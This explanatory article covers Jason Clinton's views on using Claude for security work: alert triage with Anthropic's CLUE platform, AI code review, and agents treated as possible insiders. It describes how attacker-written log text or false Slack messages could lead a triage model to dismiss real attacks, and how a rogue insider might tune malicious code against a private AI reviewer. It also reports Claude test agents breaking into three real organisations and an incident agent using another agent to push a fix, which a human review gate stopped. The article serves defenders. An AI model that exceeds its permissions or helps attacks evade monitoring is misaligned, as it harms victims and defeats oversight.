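# Jason Clinton on using AI for cyber defence

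## Who Jason Clinton is and why he expects AI to change security work

Jason Clinton is deputy chief information security officer (CISO) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and was its first CISO. In talks, interviews and articles, he argues that language models will take over much of the routine work of defending computer systems, and that defenders need them because attackers have them.

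Clinton worked at Google for 11 years before joining Anthropic in April 2023. Databricks, a data company that invited him to speak at its 2026 conference, lists ChromeOS and Android Pay among his Google projects. His last job there was Chrome infrastructure security, which meant defending against advanced persistent threats, well-funded groups, often working for governments, that break into a network and stay there. At Anthropic he took charge of an unusually wide area, from intrusion detection and compliance to IT and the physical security of the offices. When the company had about 300 employees, he told a reporter for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that held Claude's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copied that file could run the model without Anthropic's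 permission.

Clinton became deputy when Anthropic hired Vitaly Gudanets, Netflix's security chief, as its new CISO; The Stack reported both changes together. The handover probably took place in autumn 2025. The Billington CyberSecurity Summit says Gudanets joined Netflix in November 2021, and Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that he left after nearly four years.

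Clinton has set out his views mainly in these places:

- April 22, 2025: an interview on AI "virtual employees", Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025).
- 2025: a panel with security leaders from OpenAI and Google at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event (Conference Intel's *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration*).
- 2025: a talk to IT managers in Las Vegas, Clinton's *Securing the AI-Powered Future* (2025).
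- April 10, 2026: advice to security teams, written with colleagues, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*.
- May 12, 2026: a webinar for CISOs, Anthropic's *Secure the Advantage* (2026).
- June 9, 2026: a keynote with Anneka Gupta of the data security company Rubrik, Rubrik's *One Frontier* (2026).
- June 24, 2026: a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco, with a forecast of a lasting advantage for defenders (Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026)).
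- July 17, 2026: a guide to the risks of agents, Clinton's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026).
- Summer 2026: an article on software development, Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

Clinton works for a company that sells the models he recommends. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* that Anthropic released Claude Code Security, its first product aimed at security teams, in February 2026. Anthropic also markets *Claude Security*, which scans a customer's code on a schedule. The May webinar was a marketing event, and several of the texts listed above appear on Anthropic's product site beside invitations to try Claude. A Conference Intel review of the RSA panel, labelled as an AI review, found "an obvious conflict of interest" in AI companies' security chiefs announcing that defenders were ahead. But Clinton's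 own team has to work with these tools every day, which makes him a more reliable source on how the work is done than on where the market is going. Even so, most of the figures he gives come from inside Anthropic, and nobody outside can recompute them.

### What he expected in 2023 and 2024

Clinton's expectations predate the products. Around the end of 2023, he told VentureBeat that he worried about attackers finding vulnerabilities far more easily than before. He predicted that within a year, maybe two, the world would go from "Patch Tuesday", Microsoft's monthly release of security fixes, to installing patches every day. He added that Anthropic was already using Claude to develop defensive tools.

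The two years ended with 2025. In April 2026 Clinton and his colleagues still expected the main surge to come. They wrote that within 24 months AI models would find vast numbers of old bugs and chain them into working exploits, the programs or methods that turn a flaw into a break-in. The earlier forecast was about patches and this one is about bugs, but the date seems to have slipped.

In 2024 he spoke more about planning. In May he was a guest for *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), a discussion of how language models change both attack and defence. At an investor's conference he told companies not to design around the models then available, because "a 4× more powerful model" would be on the market by the time they finished a project. *Inside Enterprise AI Security*, a summary of that conversation by its host, Sierra Ventures, also mentions that models were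 already helping security teams analyse signals and test hypotheses, but it gives no measurements.

### Alerts, agents and the stages of software

In a large organisation, the team that monitors security each day is called the security operations centre, or SOC. Its software collects logs, which are records of logins, file transfers and network connections, and raises an alert when something in them matches a rule. For example, a rule might flag an account that has logged in from two countries within an hour, or a laptop that has contacted an address criminals have used before.

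Many alerts have an innocent explanation, so an analyst begins with triage, a first look to decide whether the alert is harmless, needs investigation or is an attack. To investigate, the analyst pulls more logs, finds out whose account is involved and what that person normally does, and works out what happened. Anthropic's security team built its CLUE platform (Claude Looks Up Evidence) for this work.

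Triage can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, and it wastes an analyst's time. A false negative is a real attack that the analyst misses or dismisses, and it can do much more harm. Suppose five of a team's 1,000 daily alerts are attacks. An analyst who wrongly escalates 2 per cent of the harmless ones produces about 20 false positives, four for every real attack. An analyst who dismisses everything is right 99.5 per cent of the time but misses all five attacks. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of triage, whether a person or a model does it. False negatives need to be counted separately, which is hard because people rarely go back to alerts they have dismissed.

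An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as database queries or a code editor. In Las Vegas, Clinton described a range of systems. In the simplest, a model answers yes or no to an input, and everyone knows what it can and cannot do. At the other end, a model with memory and a large set of tools explores the problem and chooses its own next step, and it begins to behave much more like a person. Clinton's July 2026 guide describes an agent at Anthropic that handles the chores of a security incident. Its three tools let it read production logs, use the chat program Slack and draft a document for the review afterwards.

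Agents are themselves vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Clinton wrote in the same guide that the success rate of these attacks keeps falling but is not zero.

Clinton uses the usual names for the stages of software development: plan, code, test, deploy and monitor. After a team plans a feature, an engineer, or now often a model, writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared codebase. Automatic tests run on the change. The team then deploys it, often first to a staging environment, which is a private copy of the live system, and afterwards monitors it for faults and intrusions. A vulnerability can enter during planning or coding, and removing it usually takes less work before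 release than after. The people who handle alerts deal with any vulnerabilities that remain at the monitoring stage.

### The argument of the Las Vegas talk

Clinton gave the IT managers in Las Vegas his fullest account of why he expects AI to change security work. He compared them to a medieval blacksmith who learns from a time traveller that factories will eventually make more horseshoes in a day than his guild makes in ten years. The blacksmith worries about jobs and the quality of the horseshoes, but does not realise that people will stop travelling by horse.

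He starts from the premise that models improve as computing power grows. He said that the computing power used to train models had risen roughly fourfold a year since the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. That rate cannot be right for the whole period, because fourfold annual growth over 68 years would multiply computing power by about 10^41, far beyond any hardware. It fits the years since about 2010 much better. If it holds, the computing power used for training will grow eightfold in 18 months and 64-fold in 36 months, the period over which Clinton expects the effects to spread through the economy.

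Clinton calls the idea that more computing power makes models more skilled the scaling laws hypothesis, and he presented it as the working assumption of the leading laboratories. He said models were also improving because Anthropic was already using Claude models to help train the next ones, so that better coding leads to better models. He expected the pace to last at least two more years.

Clinton next argues that easier coding helps attackers and defenders alike. He thought that Claude was writing 80 to 90 per cent of all code at Anthropic, and that the share might reach 98 per cent in another 18 months. His later 2026 article put it at about 80 per cent of merged code, the bottom of the earlier range. These two figures don't show an increase, though he may have been counting differently.

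The change in who could write programs mattered more in the talk. A recruiter with an English degree and no coding experience had sent the security team a Python script and asked what to do with it. This can help defenders, because a company that builds a small tool itself doesn't have to give its data to an outside supplier, which leaves one less place to attack. Clinton made an exception for products that monitor laptops and servers for intrusions, since their makers hold data that no customer could reproduce. But beginners' scripts need checking, and AI makes programming easier for attackers too.

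Clinton also said that AI gives unskilled attackers abilities once limited to skilled groups. Anthropic had recently published some evidence of this. North Korean workers had used AI models in schemes to get IT jobs under false pretences, and an attacker had automated a ransomware operation (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Clinton pointed out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own service.

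Clinton said in the talk that every defender would have to think again if a "script kiddie", an amateur who relies on other people's tools, could spend a hundred dollars on model use and reproduce an attack as complex as the one on Colonial Pipeline. That attack shut down a major fuel pipeline in the United States in 2021. Clinton was describing a hypothetical, and he cited no test in which anyone had done this at any price.

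He and his hosts have sometimes dropped the "if". In a statement for the board election of OASIS (2025), a standards body, Clinton wrote that models enable second- and third-tier attackers to reach first-tier abilities. The advertisement for the recording of Rubrik's *One Frontier* makes a stronger claim, that AI "has made nation-state-level attacks accessible to anyone". The cases Clinton cited in Las Vegas support a more modest claim, that criminals and state-linked groups use models to do more of their work.

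Clinton concluded that security teams must automate. If attacks become cheap enough to aim at everybody, a team has to defend every exposed system all the time, and it cannot hire enough people to do that. He wanted models at each stage of software development: one to catch bugs as an engineer types, another to review the change (he rates human code review poorly), and a third to attack the staging copy before a criminal attacks the live system. To secure AI agents, he trusted detection and response more than prevention, because companies are deploying AI too fast to secure it fully first. He would monitor agents much as companies watch for disloyal employees.

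He also predicted that within eight or nine months start-ups would offer the first rough AI colleagues, with names, email accounts and a seat in team meetings. He had told Axios much the same in April 2025, when he gave it a year, and had asked who would be responsible if such a colleague hacked its own company's systems during a task. In July 2026 Clinton wrote that agents with their own accounts were carrying out work over several days at Anthropic and elsewhere. By his own account, then, this forecast was about right, and more accurate than his forecast about daily patching.

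The last step of the argument is the weakest. Attackers' gains from cheap models give defenders a reason to do more, but they don't show that a model will triage an alert or review a change well enough to be trusted with it. That depends on error rates, and the talk included very few. Defenders also have options besides automation. Converge Digest reported that when Clinton spoke in San Francisco in June 2026, he recommended AI-assisted SOCs together with faster repair of known vulnerabilities and "zero-trust" networks, which check every request even when it comes from inside. A company can start on the last two without a language model.

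## Investigating alerts with Claude

Anthropic's security team has Claude review its alerts first. According to Dropzone AI's *Anthropic's Claude-Powered SOC*, Clinton said at the RSA Conference in 2025 that the company no longer ran a traditional SOC. Dropzone AI adds that Anthropic has no first- or second-tier analysts, the people who normally watch the dashboards and escalate harder cases. But Dropzone AI sells its own triage product and doesn't quote Clinton directly, and Conference Intel's summary of his RSA panel contains no such remark. The closest remark in a transcript is from Las Vegas later that year, when Clinton said that Anthropic could automate almost everything its junior staff did, in security as in other departments, and was less inclined to hire them.

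People still do the later work. Anthropic's guide for applicants to its security teams describes one team that builds the detection platform and another that investigates incidents and leads the response. If Clinton made the remark, he probably meant that nobody watches a queue of raw alerts. Security teams have long wanted this, as *Architecting the Modern SOC* (Fite, De Beer and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

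### The path of one alert

The descriptions and figures below come from Jackie Bow, the technical lead of the team that built CLUE, and from Anthropic as a company, not from Clinton. Anthropic (2026) published the fullest account on May 12, in *How Anthropic's cybersecurity team built a threat detection platform with Claude Code*.

Analysts commonly investigate a single alert using five or six tools, each with its own query language. Bow says they look less closely as the day's alerts pile up. Analysts work differently with CLUE. Suppose a rule fires because one account has failed to log in to an internal server 40 times in a night.

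1. The alert goes to CLUE Triage before any analyst sees it. Claude starts with the alert, the rule that fired, a list of relevant data sources and some guidance on investigating. Dropzone AI took this list from a sample prompt that Bow and her colleague Peter Sanford showed in 2025.
2. Claude looks for context. It can search Slack for talk of planned maintenance, read internal documents, check the code to learn what the server does, and query the data warehouse to see how many failed logins are normal.
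3. Claude gives the alert one of four labels (false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour) and a confidence score, so that analysts know where to look first. If an engineer had written in Slack that a password would change that evening, and an automatic job had kept trying the old one, "expected behaviour" would be the sensible label.
4. An analyst who wants to know more turns to CLUE Investigate and asks a question in plain English, for example which other accounts failed to log in to the server that day. A coordinating agent splits the job among sub-agents, which query the logs in parallel.
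5. CLUE combines the findings into a summary, with every query open to inspection, and the analyst decides what to do.

Anthropic says the investigation takes three to four minutes. In one demonstration, the team asked whether three contractors had, in the previous two months, opened documents they shouldn't have. CLUE finished in minutes, and Bow estimated that the manual work would take half a day or more.

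Much of the benefit seems to come from the second step. An outside monitoring product would detect the 40 failed logins but not the Slack message that explains them.

### A goal instead of a playbook

Earlier security automation mostly ran playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that people wrote in advance. The industry calls products that run them SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. A playbook for failed logins might look up where the attempts came from, check the address against a list of those known to be used by criminals, and lock the account after the tenth failure.

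Bow's team debated how tightly to constrain Claude. They chose to give it a goal and let it choose the steps, while limiting which tools it can use and which data it can reach. In *AI's Bitter Lesson for SOCs*, Bow and Sanford (2025) defended this choice with the "bitter lesson" from AI research, that general methods tend to beat systems with human reasoning written into them. They had built CLUE in about three months on an ordinary Claude model, with no extra training on security data. They argued in the abstract for their April 27 talk that making AI imitate human analysts might be holding back both the AI and the analysts (BSidesSF, 2025).

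The argument for giving Claude a goal instead of a playbook is that a playbook covers only what its author foresaw, while attackers keep trying new things. Bow says Claude often took paths the team wouldn't have prescribed and sometimes found context the team would have missed. She doesn't say how often it found such context, or how often it skipped a check that a playbook would have included.

A playbook has advantages too. It does the same thing every time, so a team can test it beforehand and know afterwards exactly which checks it made. It costs almost nothing to run, and instructions written in a log file can't make it skip a step. Claude may investigate the same alert differently on different days. Anthropic counts this as a strength, because a second investigation sometimes finds something the first one missed. But when Claude investigates an alert only once, there is no second investigation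 to catch what the first one missed.

The team is therefore experimenting with running several investigations of the same alert in parallel. If each missed one attack in five, and their mistakes were independent, two together would miss one in 25. But two runs of the same model with the same tools will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. A safeguard that uses less compute would be to require a few fixed checks on every alert and leave the rest to Claude.

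### Checking the numbers

Anthropic reports that in 30 days CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls and 12,000 queries, work that would have taken people an estimated 1,870 hours. At the reported average of 25 tool calls per investigation, that is about 1,080 investigations, and the reported average of nearly 11 queries gives almost the same number. The time estimate comes to about 1.7 hours of manual work per investigation, or about four minutes per tool call.

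The time savings are harder to reconcile. Cutting 1.7 hours to three or four minutes would be a 26- to 35-fold improvement, but Anthropic claims only "5-10x" over manual triage, which would leave each investigation at 10 to 21 minutes. The difference may be the time analysts spend reading the summary and checking the queries, in which case 5-10x is the more useful figure. The two figures may also have different baselines, since triage is usually quicker than a full investigation. Dropzone AI gives another comparison, from about 40 minutes to three.

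The 1,870 hours, equal to about 11 people working full time for a month, shouldn't be read as a saving in labour costs. Anthropic says that CLUE makes far more queries than an analyst reasonably could, so without it the team would have made fewer queries and looked at many alerts more briefly. The estimate also appears to count every tool call as useful and to leave out the work of maintaining CLUE and the cost of running the model. The team has clearly gained coverage, because CLUE now looks at every incoming alert and, in batches, at thousands of weak signals that the team previously had no time to examine.

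Anthropic also says that false positives fell from roughly one alert in three to 7 per cent. That is good for analysts, but it reveals nothing about missed attacks. Take 1,000 alerts, of which 333 are false and 667 are genuine, and compare a filter that never dismisses a genuine alert with one that dismisses a tenth of them:

| | Genuine alerts dismissed | False alerts removed | Alerts left for analysts | False share of those left |
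|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful filter | 0 | 283 | 717, of which 50 false | 7% |
| Careless filter | 67 | 288 | 645, of which 45 false | 7% |

An analyst who saw only the remaining alerts could not tell which filter the company was using.

Anthropic also doesn't define its four labels or explain which of them count towards the 7 per cent. Two thirds of its alerts were surely not attacks, so "not a false positive" must include a lot of harmless activity. If CLUE now labels as "expected behaviour" some alerts that analysts used to call false positives, the rate would fall even if the judgements were no better.

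Anthropic says accuracy is harder to quantify than speed. Its team reviews CLUE's labels and records disagreements, but is still working out how often Claude catches what analysts would have missed, and how often the reverse happens. The team keeps a transcript of every investigation, so it can trace a mistake once somebody notices it.

The hard part is noticing when Claude has dismissed a real attack. A team could have analysts recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing Claude's verdict. But if one dismissed alert in 1,000 were a real attack, a sample of 300 would contain no attacks about three times out of four. The team could find out much sooner whether Claude misses attacks by planting simulated ones among the alerts.

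### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Converge Digest reported that Clinton advises other organisations to adopt AI-assisted SOCs, so it matters whether the method works elsewhere. Meyerovich (2026), in *Breaking BOTS*, tested Claude on Boss of the SOC, a contest by the software company Splunk in which players investigate an attack and answer questions about it. Claude scored 56 per cent without any work on its instructions. The score was 100 per cent after a redesign that had the AI complete its investigation before seeing any of the questions.

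This is encouraging for CLUE's design, because the best result came from letting the AI explore first. It also shows how much depends on the engineering around the model. But players in the contest know that an attack has taken place, while a triage system has to find the few attacks among many harmless events. A perfect score in the contest doesn't measure that ability.

eSentire, which monitors other companies' networks, comes closer to measuring triage. In Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, a customer story, it reported 95 per cent agreement with its top analysts over 1,000 investigations. Agreement has the same weakness as overall accuracy. The 50 disagreements could be trivial, or they could include every serious attack in the set. The story is also marketing for both companies.

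Confidence scores could help a team decide which verdicts to recheck if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten verdicts scored at 90 per cent are right. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the scores from the company's triage models as calibrated and says that step-by-step reasoning can make the models' verdicts more accurate. Anthropic does not claim that CLUE's scores are calibrated.

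Companies disagree about who can build such a system. Dropzone AI thinks that most security teams can't. Luft (2026), in *Agentic alert triage works. Anthropic and Databricks published the staffing bill*, accepts the design but argues that firms that provide security for others need a different way to get it. Luft's company, LimaCharlie, sells to those firms. But Grow Therapy, a mental health company, says in *Threat hunt AI* that it built its own AI analyst for under $500 a month. It drew on what Anthropic had shared and on a design from Slack's security engineers, in which a "critic" agent works alongside the investigating agents. So a company can copy the basic idea without training its own models, though a cheap copy may be no better tested than the original.

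### When the evidence comes from the attacker

Attackers write some of the text a model reads during triage, a problem that most other uses of language models share only in part. A log may record a typed username, the name of an uploaded file or the subject line of an email. An attacker can put instructions in any of these, for instance to close the alert because the activity is an authorised test. The page for SANS's *SEC595*, a machine learning course for security staff, includes a session that warns of this kind of prompt injection. Its organisers say that relying on AI to triage alerts can be the best or the worst decision a team makes all year.

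CLUE's access to Slack and internal documents gives intruders another way to mislead it. An intruder with a stolen account could write that maintenance would cause failed logins that night. The message needn't contain a hidden instruction, since a false statement where CLUE will look might be enough. It could fool a human analyst too, but an analyst might ask the account's owner about it. Limits on Claude's tools reduce the damage an injected instruction can do, but they don't prevent the simplest harm, which is labelling a real attack "expected behaviour". The best protection against this is probably to stop CLUE from dismissing a serious alert without some evidence that an intruder could not have written.

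### Agents as possible insiders

The agents that do this work are also a security risk. In Las Vegas, Clinton compared them to disloyal employees because of the access they need. He gave the example of an agent that makes presentation slides. It needs a virtual desktop and perhaps a web browser for the office software, so it needs the kind of account a person has instead of the usual service account, which lets a program do one narrow job. Clinton also expects agents to collect permissions over the years, as employees do when their colleagues come to trust them.

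Clinton suggested reviving user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). This software profiles what each user or machine normally does and raises an alarm when something falls outside that profile. He called it a fad from about five years earlier that had turned out far too noisy, but didn't explain why it would be less noisy with agents.

The noise comes from the large number of harmless events. A company with 500 agents that each take 2,000 actions a day has a million actions to check daily. If the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day. Agents may also be harder to profile than people, because their behaviour varies more. CLUE, for example, investigates the same alert in different ways, so software that compares its actions with its past behaviour could flag a useful new approach as suspicious.

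Clinton's version avoids some of this, because he would compare an agent's actions with what a person had asked it to do. A slide-making agent that opens salary records stands out regardless of its past behavior. CLUE may offer another remedy, because a team can handle many more false alarms if a model can investigate an odd event in a few minutes. The risk then is that the model will miss real attacks. If Claude is checking other Claude agents, the text that misled an agent may also mislead the checker.

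Events in 2026 supported Clinton's worry more than his remedy. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. In his account of the search, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos noted that Anthropic found the break-ins by reading its own transcripts. Anthropic published the result at the end of July, about three months after the first break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three victims had not noticed anything. By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and counted four cases, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

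Those agents had been told to hack in what was meant to be a closed test, so they differ from an office agent that misbehaves. Still, Anthropic had a record of their actions and didn't look at it in time. A company that relies on detection has to read its logs soon enough to stop the activity they record.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, outsiders tested Anthropic's own detection. Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, and other reporters covered the case after The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for sales and administration. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI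 Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported from the draft that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said the agents had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also disputed the headline. Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours cover only the successful part, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* explains. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Cathedral had worked under Anthropic's programme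 for outside researchers, though Anthropic says it didn't fully follow the rules.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives a longer account. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said that every company has trouble with outside software that connects to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. This fits Clinton's argument that each outside supplier adds a place to attack.

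The only evidence about detection is Anthropic's own account. A representative told reporters that monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day. It isn't clear whether that was the day of the first flag or the day of the report. The press accounts don't specify which alert fired, how long the agents had been inside by then, or whether CLUE was involved. "Some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest. The agents had read internal data before they lost access, but they did not reach the most valuable systems. That may be due as much to prevention as to monitoring, since Anthropic had by September reduced standing access to the systems that hold model weights and customer data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

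## Reviewing code and finding vulnerabilities with Claude

Removing a vulnerability before release prevents the alerts it could cause later. In his 2026 article on software development, Clinton explains how Anthropic looks for vulnerabilities from the planning stage onwards and has Claude check the code, most of which Claude also wrote. His team wants to stop malicious changes by agents that attackers have compromised or misled, tampered third-party software that an agent assumes is safe, and ordinary programming mistakes.

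The mistakes are harder to catch because there is much more code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer has to read every line, useful or not. If the same engineers reviewed everything by hand, they could give each line only about an eighth as much attention as before.

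### From the design to the live system

| Stage | Check | Who or what performs it | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Compare the design with known attack techniques | Claude | The project's own team can approve a launch that Claude rates low-risk |
| Code | Follow security rules, and review code during writing | Claude | No compulsory decision yet |
| Test | Review each pull request | Several Claude agents and conventional scanners | People review regulated and critical code, and a sample of automated approvals |
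| Deploy | Attack the staging copy | Outside testers, conventional scanners and, increasingly, AI | Clinton names no specific decision |
| Monitor | Diagnose faults behind production alerts | A Claude agent with one job | A person reviews the fix before release |

Design review was one of the first tasks the security team automated. Claude reads a project's design document, compares it with MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attack techniques), and suggests likely weaknesses and remedies. The team later connected it to an index of company policies, past decisions and related systems so that Claude could fill in what the document left out. Clinton says this saved most of the application security team's time. He also thinks the review matters less than it did, because engineers can now build several prototypes in hours and a design mistake no longer wastes months. If Claude wrongly rates a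 project low-risk, the project's own team can approve it without a security specialist looking at the design.

When writing code, Claude reads instructions from files named CLAUDE.md, where Anthropic keeps its rules for secure code. If an agent finds a program that builds a database query directly from what a user types, which would let an attacker insert commands, a rule against that mistake goes into the file for future code. Security teams have long written such guidelines but had trouble getting people to follow them. Claude can also fail to follow them, so it reviews the code as it writes and can run a separate security check before submitting it. It works on remote machines that can connect only to approved addresses, which limits where an agent could send stolen data after a prompt injection.

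Several agents review the pull request, each covering a narrow subject and with access to records of past incidents. Static analysis tools, which search code for known kinds of error without running it, also add comments. Further tests check rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data. These tests can trigger a manual review.

In March 2026, Anthropic's product announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the tool would not approve pull requests, because that was "still a human call". Clinton, writing later that year, describes automated approvals, with human review kept for regulated or truly critical code. Either Anthropic changed its practice within months, or it allows more automation in reviewing its own code than it offered to customers.

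In staging, outside testers attack major launches, and conventional tools periodically probe the running software. Anthropic is adding continuous AI scans because the code changes constantly and periodic tests soon go out of date. These scans look for mistakes in how services interact. For example, a payment service and a login service might each rely on the other to check a user's permissions, so neither does. A reviewer who reads only one of them may miss the problem.

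The incident agent from Clinton's July guide looks for the cause of a fault after release. It sometimes drafts a fix but cannot deploy one. Its job differs from CLUE's, which is to investigate possible intrusions.

### Safeguards for the reviewers

Anthropic sorts its code by risk before deciding what to automate, and some whole codebases still require human approval. A new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where a person must approve its comments. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it. Once the team trusts the reviewer, people check a sample of its approvals, weighted towards risky code. The team treats the agents as possible insider threats, and a central log records every approval, tool call and message between agents, along with the information the agent used.

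The planted malicious changes are probably the best of these safeguards, because the team knows the right answer beforehand. Sampling approvals works only if the person rereading the code notices what Claude missed. The risk weighting could also fail if it relies on Claude's judgement and Claude repeats its original mistake. Clinton doesn't report how many planted changes the reviewers have caught, and readers could learn more about the reviewers from that number than from any he publishes.

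Each agent also has its own identity, with only the permissions its job requires. Clinton learned that this was not enough when the incident agent, after a model upgrade, asked another Claude agent to push a fix. A human review gate caught it. He concluded that security teams should limit what an agent can reach and do, including through other agents, rather than rely on its instructions or their own beliefs about what the model can do.

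Agents at Anthropic now routinely talk to each other on Slack, so one agent can in effect use another's permissions. The incident also shows the value of requiring human approval, which Anthropic is removing in some cases. If the fix had been to code that agents are allowed to approve by themselves, perhaps no person would have seen the request.

### What the published figures measure

Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments has grown from 16 to 54 per cent. Anthropic had already given the same figures in March, as the shares before and after it introduced its review tool. They measure how often reviews produce comments, rather than how many bugs are found or how serious those bugs are. A tool could reach 100 per cent by making one plausible remark on every change, while catching only the three worst bugs of the year would hardly change the figure.

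The share of pull requests that receive comments also depends on their size. The tool comments on 84 per cent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, but on 31 per cent of those with fewer than 50. If engineers submit larger changes now that Claude writes most of the code, the share would rise even if the reviewers were no better.

Anthropic has some evidence that the comments are useful. Engineers mark less than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect, and Clinton says reviewers must now write a proof that a finding is valid. In one case the tool stopped a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards they would have missed it. But busy engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it, so the real error rate is probably higher than 1 per cent.

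Clinton's other main figure, which is closer to a count of bugs, comes from past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. People had already let these bugs through, so the estimate suggests that Claude adds something to human review. The incidents presumably include outages and other faults, so the figure isn't a catch rate for security flaws.

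Retrospective tests also tend to overstate how well the reviewer performs. Clinton's reviewers have access to records of past incidents, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it withheld those records during the test or how many false alarms the same reviews would have raised. A fairer test would run the reviewers on new changes, record their verdicts, and wait to see which bugs appeared.

Clinton's two figures for Claude's share of the code, 80 to 90 per cent in 2025 and about 80 per cent in 2026, can both be right because they measure different things. According to a footnote in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's public estimates of 90 per cent or more include scripts and experiments. The 80 per cent figure covers only lines merged into production, and Anthropic calls it conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps.

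Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19 per cent of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35 per cent, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. But automatic approval of a fifth of the changes can't explain all of that improvement, and downtime measures reliability, not security.

### The 25 per cent argument

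Clinton told the IT managers in Las Vegas that human code review was "maybe 25% effective", because many reviewers see a complicated change and click "approve". He argued that using a model would be an obvious gain if it could stop 50 per cent of bugs. The 25 per cent figure was an illustration for which he cited no study, and the 50 per cent figure was hypothetical.

The 25 per cent is a reasonable guess for informal reviews. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives 25 per cent as the typical share of defects they find, and 60 per cent for formal inspections, in which several people prepare separately and follow a set procedure. A model that finds 50 per cent of defects would therefore do better than the informal reviews most companies use, but worse than formal inspections, which are much slower but are the best review method people know of.

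Security flaws may be harder to find than other defects. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so catch rates alone can be misleading, because a reviewer can catch more bugs just by reporting more suspected ones.

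Even if Clinton's numbers were right, the gain would depend on how a company used the model. If people keep reviewing as before and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the two together catch 62.5 per cent of bugs. If the model replaces them, it catches 50 per cent, and some bugs that only people would have noticed get through. The estimate from claude.ai can't be used to measure that loss, because it covers only bugs that people missed and Claude might have caught.

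The growing amount of code matters even more. Suppose reviewers used to face 100 bugs a month and caught 25, so 75 got through. Eight times as much code, with the same number of bugs per line, would contain 800 bugs, and a model that caught half of them would let 400 through. To keep the number at 75, the whole process would have to catch about 91 per cent. Clinton's plan therefore depends on his earlier checks, which prevent some bugs and catch others before the pull request.

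Clinton also described code review as the standard protection against a single rogue employee, and said that companies use it to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law on financial reporting. Catch rates don't capture this protection. Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, a rogue employee is trying to get past review, and may be able to run a similar AI reviewer in private and rewrite the malicious change until it passes. A model that stops half of all accidental bugs could therefore stop far fewer deliberate ones. Anthropic's practice of planting malicious changes tests for this, provided that the people who plant them get as many attempts as a real insider would.

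### Do several reviewers share blind spots?

Clinton prefers several narrow reviewers to one general one, partly because, in his words, they "do not share biases and blindspots". How much the extra reviewers help depends largely on whether this is true. If four reviewers each catch 30 per cent of bugs and their mistakes are independent, a bug has a 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, chance of escaping them all, so together they catch about 76 per cent. If they all miss the same bugs, together they catch 30 per cent, the same as one reviewer.

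Different instructions and separate context windows (the material each agent has in view) help, because one agent's mistaken conclusion doesn't influence the next. But agents that run on the same model are likely to share some mistakes, as with CLUE's parallel investigations. The 76 per cent doesn't apply if each agent has a narrow subject, such as login flaws for one and leaked passwords for another, because only one of them is really looking for any particular bug.

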